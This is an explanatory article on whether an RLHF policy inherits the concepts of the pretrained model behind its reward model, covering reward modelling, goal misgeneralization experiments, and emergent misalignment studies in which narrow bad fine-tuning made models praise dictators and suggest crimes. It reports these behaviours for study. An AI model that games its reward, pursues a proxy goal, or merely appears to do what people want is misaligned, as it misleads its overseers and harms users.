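# Whether a policy inherits the concepts of the pretrained model that rewards it

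## How a policy learns from a reward model, and how their goals can differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of what the system does. One neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each sample. A second network, the policy, acts or writes answers, and training changes it to get higher scores. The method became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of several stages that developers now apply to a language model after its initial training.

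Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same pretrained language model. But the reward model may represent what the developers want while the policy learns to pursue something else that scored equally well. Whether the shared origin prevents this depends partly on what the reward model passes to the policy during training.

### Pretraining, backbone and output layer

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, in light of the tokens before it. Developers begin with random parameters and pretrain the network on a very large body of text. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the task as minimising the average over that text of

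−log π(next token | all earlier tokens),

where π is the probability that the network assigns. Each step of training therefore raises the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Most such models are transformers. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms the result. The last layer produces one vector per token, called the final hidden state. An output layer converts this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Everything below the output layer is called the backbone.

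The backbone holds most of what pretraining has produced, including the model's concepts. A concept, or feature, is something the network represents internally in a form that later computation can use, such as whether a film review is favourable or where a coin lies in a video game. Developers can reuse the backbone for another purpose by replacing the output layer, which is how they make reward models.

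### From comparisons to a score

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers usually fine-tune it first on examples of good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using about 13,000 prompts. They then had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair records a prompt x, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

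To connect scores with choices, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise, over all pairs, the average of

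−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

This loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher and close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss.

The layer that produces the score is very small. In the usual design, according to Lambert, it takes the final hidden state h at the last token of the answer and computes a weighted sum of its entries:

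score = w · h + b.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started their reward model with random weights w on top of a pretrained backbone. If the backbone already represents the quality that people are judging, training mostly consists of finding that representation. That would explain why 5,000 comparisons were enough in their experiments on style, where people preferred the resulting policy to the original model 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

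Reward models of this kind agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models agreed 72.4% of the time with labelers from groups included in training and 69.6% of the time with labelers from a group left out of it. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

### From a score to a policy

The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. Training then repeats a short cycle. It draws a prompt x from a dataset, samples an answer y from the policy, and runs the reward model on the two together to get one number. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

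A × ∇ log π(y | x),

where ∇ denotes the derivative with respect to θ. The derivative gives the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled answer more probable. The factor A, the advantage, measures how far the score lies above or below what the policy could be expected to earn. A positive A makes the answer more probable in future and a negative A makes it less so. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate A and how they keep each step small. Proximal policy optimization, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, estimates it with the help of a further network, the critic, that predicts the reward still to come.

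Left to itself, this procedure can drive a language model into high-scoring nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ).

The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting one. The constant β controls the strength of the penalty for moving. Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to preserve variety, keep the text coherent, and keep the policy to the kind of answer on which the reward model's scores are valid.

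In the standard procedure, the reward model passes only a number, the score, to the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the objective is not differentiable because an answer is a string of discrete tokens. No derivative therefore passes from the score back through the reward model's layers and into the policy. Whatever the hidden state h represents, the linear layer reduces it to the score, which only scales a derivative computed through the policy's own network.

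While Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a model to write positive text, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. They had told their labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in fluent English, even when the prompt was innocent. The reward model still distinguished good text from bad, but the policy learned to write the bad text because the sign of the reward was reversed.

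Suppose two reward models compute their scores from different concepts but give the same score to every answer the policy samples in training. If the two training runs start from the same policy and use the same random draws, they make the same updates and end with the same policy. The runs can differ if something else in training depends on the reward model's internals, as when Ouyang and colleagues started their critic from the reward model's weights. Otherwise, if the policy acquires only one of the two concepts, the cause must be its starting weights and architecture, the samples, or any weights it shares with the reward model.

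A grader is whatever gives the score in training, and a reward model is one kind. Another is a judge, a language model that developers prompt to score another model's output without specially training it to do so. In mathematics and programming, the grader is often an ordinary program that checks the answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* uses one formula for human-preference rewards and these checkable rewards, since they differ only in where the reward comes from.

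### The ideal policy, and where training enforces it

With the penalty in place, it is possible to write down the policy at which training aims. For each prompt it is

π*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, that the starting policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and that they score 0 and 2. With β = 1 the ideal policy gives them about 55% and 45%. With β = 0.5, a weaker penalty, it gives them about 14% and 86%. An answer to which the starting policy gave no probability at all stays at zero, whatever its score.

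*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. For a single prompt, the expected score minus the penalty equals

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy for that prompt. The formula can also be inverted to give each answer an implicit reward based on how much training has raised its probability.

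This result depends heavily on the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this model as a prior, which the reward updates as evidence updates a belief. If the pretrained model is more likely to answer in some ways than others, the trained policy keeps that tendency wherever the reward scores do not outweigh it.

In practice, training reaches π* only roughly because, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, many of the usual algorithms optimise approximations to the objective. The limited range of training prompts matters more. The full objective averages the single-prompt expressions over the prompts drawn in training, which for InstructGPT came from a set of 31,000. A kind of prompt that never comes up contributes nothing to the average. One could still run the reward model on such a prompt and calculate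 what the ideal policy would answer, but training does not include that calculation, so the trained policy's answer depends on how parameters that changed in response to other prompts generalise.

### Wrong rewards and wrong generalization

A policy can end up with the wrong goal because the reward was wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match its designer's actual preferences. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, for example, the reward favoured something other than good summaries, and the policy learned to produce it. After 60,000 comparisons, the policy mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising online posts and 98% of the time with news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written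 ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the rewards are correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a policy that keeps its abilities in a new situation but applies them to a goal other than the intended one. A policy's "goal" here is the outcome that its actions competently bring about, and the word implies nothing about desires. In the new situation, bad behaviour caused by misgeneralization scores badly, unlike bad behaviour caused by a misspecified reward, and it would have scored badly in training had the situation come up there. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes the same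 distinction. It lists this kind of misgeneralization among the problems of the policy, separately from those of the reward model, and classes it as one that better RLHF cannot fully remove.

The standard demonstrations are now dated. Langosco and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on the pixels of simple video games, without using any pretrained model. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

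The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers intended. The problem was that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so no reward could distinguish the intended goal of reaching the coin from the proxy goal of reaching the end. A perfect reward model would have given the same rewards on those levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often in the test.

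Two maze experiments varied the design. In the first, a mouse was trained to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position over a larger region in training helped, but location continued to guide the agent until the region was quite large. In the second maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so location could not serve as a proxy. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem). The agent followed color rather than shape, although the training reward had favored neither. The designers could have meant either color or shape, so this is misgeneralization only if they meant shape.

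Another CoinRun test is more relevant to networks with a common backbone, because the policy and its critic were output layers on one shared body. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates rose at the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases. The shared body had thus supported two different proxies, "reach the wall" for the critic and "move right" for the policy. It is therefore unsafe to assume that shared weights mean a shared goal. The test is weak evidence about reward models, however, because a critic predicts future reward instead of defining it, and this body had no pretrained concept of a coin to pass on.

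With language models it is harder to tell misgeneralization from a faulty reward. Ngo and colleagues report a conjecture that InstructGPT's competent answers to harmful questions, such as how to commit crimes, came from misgeneralization rather than a faulty reward. But Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training, and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation, so the reward itself may have favoured the harmful answers.

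### Three grades of inheritance

To say that a policy "inherits" a concept from the pretrained model behind its reward model can mean three things of increasing strength.

In the weakest sense of inheriting a concept, the concept is available: the policy's network represents it in a form that later computation could use. In a game with a coin, for example, one might be able to read the coin's position from the policy's hidden state. We can infer little about the policy's behaviour from this. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them when it writes code. A model needs the concept of a mistake both to correct mistakes and to avoid making them.

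A policy uses a concept when erasing or altering its representation of that concept would change its behaviour. But a policy can use a concept without having it as a goal. For example, an agent might use the coin only as a sign that the end of the level is near, and run past it when it lies anywhere else.

The concept steers the policy when it determines what the policy pursues in new situations, including those where the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. The CoinRun agent did not meet this standard, because it did not turn back for a coin in the middle of a level. This is the grade that matters for AI safety, and high reward cannot show that a policy has reached it if training rewarded the goal and the proxy together.

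A good reward model addresses misspecification by making the scores follow the intended goal. Researchers dispute whether it does anything more when it and the policy come from the same pretrained model. In that case, the policy starts with the same concepts available, including those the reward model uses to compute its scores. Training could make the policy rely more on those concepts until they guide its behavior. But training could equally strengthen another concept from the pretrained model that fits the scores just as well.

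## What a reward model and a policy can share

Two networks that come from the same pretrained model may have identical weights only before their training begins, or they may share weights throughout. The table lists the main designs, roughly from the least sharing to the most. In it, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights, and a probe is a small classifier that takes a network's hidden states as input.

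| Design | In common at the start | What can drift apart |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated networks, such as a vision-language model that scores a small game agent | Nothing | Everything; the agent forms its concepts in its own training |
| Two models from one pretrained family | Similar architecture and training data | All the weights, which may differ from the outset |
| Two copies of one checkpoint | Every weight below the output layer | Every weight, once the two training runs begin |
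| A probe on a frozen copy of the policy's starting model | Every weight below the output layer | The policy's weights, while the scorer's stay fixed |
| A reward model that receives the policy's hidden states | The policy's current states, and possibly no weights | The two backbones, and the fit between them |
| One backbone with two output layers | The backbone, throughout training | The output layers, and the concepts on which each relies |
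| One model that judges its own answers | All the weights, throughout training | How the model answers and how it judges |

### Separate networks

A vision-language model, trained on images and text, can score a video of a game agent without sharing anything with it. The agent may be a small network with random starting weights, as in CoinRun. Even if the scorer recognises coins easily, the agent starts with no concept of a coin and receives only a number from the scorer, so any such concept has to form during the agent's own training.

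Models from the same family are more alike because they usually have similar architectures and training data. Their weights may still be unrelated, and models of different sizes cannot have the same weights. A concept found in two such models may therefore take a different form in each. Open training recipes sometimes mix families. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a single public reward model, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, to train both a Llama 3 policy and a policy from Alibaba's Qwen family.

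*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) describes using the same architecture for the policy and the reward model, and often the same initial checkpoint and dataset, as standard practice. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on summaries of Reddit posts, then started both the reward model and the policy from the result. Both networks began with the same knowledge of summaries, but the reward model then learned from human comparisons and the policy from the reward model's scores.

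During training, a policy can also move away from the starting point it shares with the reward model. In the experiments where Ziegler and colleagues collected human judgements continuously, they trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning and 19 more times during it. They restarted the reward model from the original language model each time, while the policy kept the changes from its earlier training.

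### Why developers want a common origin

When Meta built Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chat model, it started the reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would share its knowledge. Meta was concerned that a mismatch in information could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, meaning fluent but false statements. For example, if the policy has learned that a certain battle took place in 1415 but the reward model has not, an answer with the wrong date may score as well as one with the right date. Training would then not favour the correct answer.

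Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later co-wrote both of the OpenAI papers above, described a more general form of the problem in 2016. Suppose an overseer scores the actions of a less capable agent. If the overseer knows more than the agent about what is good, the agent's best estimate of its score is also its best estimate of how good the action is. But the agent has one advantage over even a much smarter overseer, because it has evidence about how it chose the action. In Christiano's example, an agent that has to draw an original picture instead copies an existing one with small changes. The agent needs to have seen only one picture to copy it, whereas the overseer may have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect the copying.

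This became known as the problem of informed oversight. The wiki entry *informed oversight* describes an agent A that takes an action y and an overseer B that scores it. The score B(y) should be an efficient estimate of the action's true value U(y) from A's perspective. One attempted solution lets B see A's thought processes as well as the action, so that B can use all the information A has. According to the entry, however, B would then need to understand something about A's mental architecture, and a more generic solution would be better.

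A reward model that starts as a copy of the policy partly answers this objection. It has the same architecture, and if the policy memorised a picture in pretraining, so did the copy. A transformer's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text it processes, so an exact copy that processes the prompt and the policy's full output reproduces the states the policy had while writing. The match becomes approximate once training changes either network.

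In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry about the later stages of training, which they call "competence mismatch": the policy keeps improving while the reward model stays frozen, until the reward model can no longer give accurate feedback on the policy's answers. Meta dealt with this by collecting new comparisons of answers from the latest Llama 2-Chat and updating its reward models with them.

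These reasons all concern the scorer's knowledge. They are reasons to expect more accurate scores, and so less reward misspecification, but they do not show what goal the policy will learn from those scores. The rewards in CoinRun were already correct, so even a scorer with all the agent's knowledge could not have improved them. We would need a further argument, about which concepts the policy comes to use, to conclude that it will pursue what the scorer recognises.

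Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims sometimes conflict. Both started from chat checkpoints. On helpfulness comparisons in which labelers found one answer significantly better, the helpfulness model agreed with them 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. On the corresponding safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with labelers 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. The two models started with much the same concepts but learned to weigh them differently because their training data differed. The training of a policy and a reward model differs more than the training of these two reward models did.

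### Rewards taken from hidden states

Some designers compute rewards directly from a model's hidden states instead of training a whole copy of the model to score text. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear probes predicted, before a model answered, whether its answer would be correct. If the hidden states already contain this information, a small probe may be enough to turn it into a reward.

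In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They collected Gemma's long factual answers and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check each claim with web search. They then trained probes on Gemma's hidden states to predict Gemini's verdicts. During reinforcement learning, one probe picked out doubtful claims, and the policy had to maintain, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections.

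During training, the scoring probes took their input from a frozen copy of the starting model. This was a precaution, because a policy whose own states determined the reward might learn to change those states instead of its claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

The trained system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, but most of the reduction came from probe-assisted corrections to the policy's text. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 percentage points. Inserting them as the policy wrote accounted for another 35, because the policy then made fewer errors in what followed. Without the probes, the policy hallucinated 10% less than the original model. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so errors it makes consistently would not show up in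 these figures.

Prasad and colleagues also ran the scoring probes on the trained policy's hidden states, though the probes had never been fitted to them. Using these scores to choose the best of 32 attempts gave about the same rate of successful corrections and retractions as using scores from the frozen model's states. After 360 steps of training, the concept was therefore still available in the policy in nearly the same form. This is inheritance in the weakest sense, and the comparison comes from a single training run.

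Huang and colleagues pass the hidden states in the opposite direction, from the policy as it currently stands to a separate reward model. They call the method R2M, for Real-Time Aligned Reward Model. Its purpose is to help the reward model keep up as the policy's answers change. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the system records its last-layer hidden states for every token.
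2. The reward model processes each answer in the ordinary way and produces its own final hidden state. An added attention layer uses this state to pick out relevant information from the policy's states.
3. The output layer scores a weighted mixture of the two results. The weight on the reward model's original state falls as training goes on.
4. After the policy has learned from the scores, the reward model updates its added attention layer and its output layer. Its backbone stays frozen.

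The updates in the last part require no new human judgements. For each prompt, R2M uses the answers it scored highest and lowest as the chosen and rejected answers in a Bradley–Terry loss. A second term spreads out the scores within a group, because the answers become more alike late in training.

On held-out comparisons, the original reward model chose the preferred answer 72.3% of the time. Connecting the policy's states without training the new layer lowered accuracy to 68.3% with the Qwen policy and 69.2% with the Llama policy. Training the layer raised accuracy to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively. The policies also improved. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Replacing the policy's states with random noise lowered it to 25.4%, so the gain depended on what the states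 contained. Retraining only the output layer, without the policy's states, gave 31.0%.

The Qwen policy gained less, going from 21.9% to 24.8%, and its reward model came from another family. The two policies also differed in size, so model family may not explain the difference. The Qwen result shows that a reward model can use a policy's hidden states without sharing any weights with it. R2M gives the reward model better access to the policy's concepts, but the policy still gets back only a number, as in the standard procedure, so it gains no new access to the reward model's concepts.

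### One backbone for both tasks

Sharing a single backbone, with one output layer for acting and another for scoring, would link the policy and reward model more tightly, since training on either task would change the weights that both use. Ziegler and colleagues hoped that reinforcement learning might improve the reward model by giving the backbone extra training, that the reward model might stay strong enough to keep the policy from exploiting it, and that one pass through the network would serve for both acting and scoring.

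They made several attempts but could not get the design to work because the data was too imbalanced. The reward model had at most 60,000 human-labelled samples, while the policy trained on 2 million episodes. To keep the shared network good at scoring through that much policy training, they had to go over the human data many times, and it overfitted. The attempts did not get far enough to show whether a policy with a shared backbone would have taken on the reward model's goal.

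Ziegler and colleagues had used one network for a different pair, the policy and its critic. Stiennon and colleagues compared that arrangement with two separate networks and found that the separate ones earned clearly higher reward. They attributed this to early critic updates, which can partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining when the two share a network. Separate networks also let them start the critic from the reward model's weights. Their comparison did not include a policy combined with the reward model, though it is sometimes taken as evidence against that design.

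Sharing does work in some settings. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three network designs for learning Go on a 9×9 board, where the program must both choose moves and estimate their value. With one backbone and two output layers, the program's win rate against a fixed opponent rose to 89%. With a single output layer for both tasks, it never exceeded 3%. Two fully separate networks learned faster at first but ended at the same level as the shared backbone, using twice as much computation. The experiment shows that one backbone can support both acting and evaluating, but it doesn't resolve the difficulties with language models, because these networks had no pretrained knowledge to lose and game results took the place of a reward model.

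*Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) avoids damaging the policy by keeping two channels inside one transformer. The policy channel is the original model, unchanged. The reward channel runs alongside it and draws on its representations at every layer, so it can build on all the policy's concepts. Because training updates only the reward channel, learning to score cannot change the policy. The policy therefore cannot gain concepts from the reward channel, as it might if the two shared a jointly trained backbone.

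### Models that judge their own answers

Several recent recipes do away with the separate scorer. In URPO, which Lu and colleagues developed at the chip company Moore Threads, one language model both writes answers and judges them. Its training mixes three kinds of data. On mathematics and similar problems, a program checks the model's answers. On open-ended requests, the model writes several answers, then receives all of them in a new prompt that asks for scores, and these scores become the rewards. The third kind of data teaches the model to judge. It scores answers that already have a known order of preference, and its reward is Kendall's τ,

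τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs).

Four answers make six pairs. If the model orders five pairs correctly and one wrongly, its reward is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Lu and colleagues consider this outside data essential, because a model that learned only from its own judgments might exploit the weaknesses in those judgments.

The URPO paper compares its single model with a conventional policy and separately trained reward model, using Qwen2.5-7B. The single model scored 44.84 against 42.24 on AlpacaEval and 35.66 against 32.66 on a set of reasoning tests. It was also slightly better than the separate reward model at picking out the better answer, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, which tests that ability. *SPARK* (2025) takes a similar approach to problems with checkable answers. It reuses the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning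 to train the same model to judge answers and reflect on mistakes.

In a mathematical sense, every language model is already a scorer of its own answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers reward models of the form

r(answer) = Σ log π(token | everything before it),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Each policy π defines exactly one such reward model, and each such reward model defines one policy. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 gets log 0.1, or about −2.3. With this score, the answers that the model rates highest are by definition the ones it is most likely to write, so its scoring and its behaviour cannot come apart.

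In URPO, by contrast, the model judges complete answers in response to a different prompt, and its verdicts are not mathematically required to match the probabilities it uses when it writes. A model can therefore use the same weights to rate an answer highly and still seldom produce it. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

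## The case that a shared backbone passes on the goal

The optimistic view is that if a policy and its reward model start from the same checkpoint, training will tend to make the policy pursue the concept that the reward model draws on. The argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining has already put the intended concept into the policy's backbone.
2. A reward carries little information, so training on rewards mostly selects among the concepts the policy has and seldom builds new ones.
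3. A concept that people and models both find natural is easy to select, because the network represents it simply and a small change to the weights is enough to act on it.
4. The penalty for leaving the starting model makes large changes expensive. The policy stays close to the network in which those concepts formed and has little room to develop a contrived goal that happens to earn the same reward.

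On this view, the CoinRun agent is a poor guide to language models because it had no concept of a coin for training to select. A policy that already recognised coins would only have to connect that recognition to its actions.

### Human values as a natural concept

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave an early and detailed version of the argument in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. In his example, a program that simulated every molecule in a forest could predict the forest without containing a simple representation of a tree. Real networks don't have enough computing power for this, so they have to summarise. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to anything far away, so a useful summary leaves them out. Wentworth calls a concept that keeps only the information relevant at a distance a natural abstraction. He points out that networks with different architectures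 and training data develop a neuron, or a simple direction in their hidden states, that represents "tree". He estimated a roughly 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would represent human values in a similarly simple way.

In the second stage, developers train the system on data about what people want. This data is always an imperfect proxy for what people value. But a learner that already represents human values can score well by using that representation directly. In Wentworth's words, it would use "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy".

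This works only if the data is good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how people produced it. If raters consistently favour confident answers, for example, "what the raters will approve" eventually fits the data better than "what is good for people". Wentworth warned that the window between the two "may not even exist". He gave the second stage a 10–20% chance if the first succeeds, and the whole path about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only appears to do what people want, since people would keep systems that appear to.

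Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, illustrated the third step in a reply. If a stranger points to two power outlets in turn, an onlooker will think of power outlets, even though "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver" fits both examples equally well. Byrnes added that we don't need a theory of natural abstractions to explain how a model trained on human language could acquire a concept of human values, because people write about values. But he called the concept, as people use it, "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things", and thought 10% was much too high. Another commenter restated Wentworth's idea in terms of sample complexity, the number of labelled examples a learner needs. Human values may be complicated to describe from scratch but simple to describe using concepts the model has already learned, in which case the model needs far fewer labels.

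Wentworth later clarified that he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about human values themselves, which vary more across cultures. The argument is therefore stronger when the intended goal is a coin than when it is the user's good.

In *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were more confident. Mikhail Samin (2023) quotes their essay at length and disputes it in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. Belrose and Pope argue that values "must remain simple enough to be learned by children within a few years", so they should also be easy for AI systems to learn. They also argue that if an AI learns morality before it becomes powerful, "it will want to help us ensure it stays moral". They expect training to dismantle any machinery for a secret plan in a network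 and turn it into something that improves performance.

### Which of these arguments concern sharing

Wentworth, Belrose and Pope all make arguments about what a pretrained learner will do with feedback. None of these arguments requires the feedback to come from a network that shares the learner's backbone. Wentworth says outright that the exact kind of data and learning does not matter.

Beren Millidge comes closer to an argument about sharing in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He observes that the reward model is often just a linear layer or a small network on top of the model that does policy optimisation. Because such a small addition works well, he infers that the backbone already contains most of what is needed to judge outcomes, and that values come "mostly 'for free'" with pretraining. He concludes that the ability to judge outcomes will generalise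 further than the ability to achieve them.

That conclusion is about the reward model. Millidge says he does not completely understand how training instils values in a policy that acts partly from habit and partly by planning. He also warns that a policy can find flaws in a reward model if it optimises against it without restraint and one network can represent much more than the other, a gap he says is typical of current systems. Building both from one checkpoint would narrow that gap. This is a reason to share a backbone, but it concerns the quality of the scores rather than the values the policy learns.

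*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that a preference model (another name for a reward model) may learn hardly any new concepts and instead reuse those of the pretrained model, perhaps slightly altered or recombined. The paper calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. If it is right, a policy trained from the same pretrained model would start with nearly every concept the preference model uses to score it.

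### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The main evidence that fine-tuning draws on pretrained concepts comes from cases in which fine-tuning went wrong. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. They found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

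Insecure code contains no praise of dictators, so the model must have learned to connect the two elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that pretraining teaches a model many characters, or personas, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious persona lowers the training loss by making the insecure code more probable, but it also makes the persona's other behavior more probable.

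Wang and colleagues at OpenAI first showed that the effect was not limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

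They then looked for the persona inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Wang and colleagues trained one on GPT-4o's hidden states over pretraining text and got 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after the bad training and steered the model with each by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote. This left ten features that caused misalignment in the original GPT-4o when added and reduced it in the misaligned models when subtracted.

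The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity distinguished every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when just 5% of the training data was bad, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

In the most relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a judge that rewarded wrong answers in a single field. The trained models became broadly misaligned, and their written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A model fine-tuned on examples might have copied the character of whatever wrote them, but a score contains much less information than an example. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps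 because training was "tapping into a representation already present in the model". This is the second step of the optimists' argument, applied to an unwanted concept.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the bad training begins. The test ran the same answers through an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the hidden states gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would. Removing the directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the extracted directions to the unmodified model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

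In Nadaf's experiment, removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result does not show that the persona was needed only for the broad effect. The model had also already gone through instruction tuning, so the structure may not come from pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, but they did not retrain the model from scratch to see where its personas arose.

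*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features by comparing four open-weight models before and after bad training. Steering single features induced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Fine-tuning on human-written documents linked to these features did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did. Even when a model contains a persona and its training data includes matching text, training therefore does not always select that persona.

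*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, that bad training partly destroys a model's ability to keep personas distinct, as well as shifting it towards a darker one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how easily models switch back. Wang and colleagues had restored a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, as if training switched the model between existing personas. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage*, near-instant recovery came largely from a difference in the length of the training responses. When the lengths were equalised, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered.

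### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

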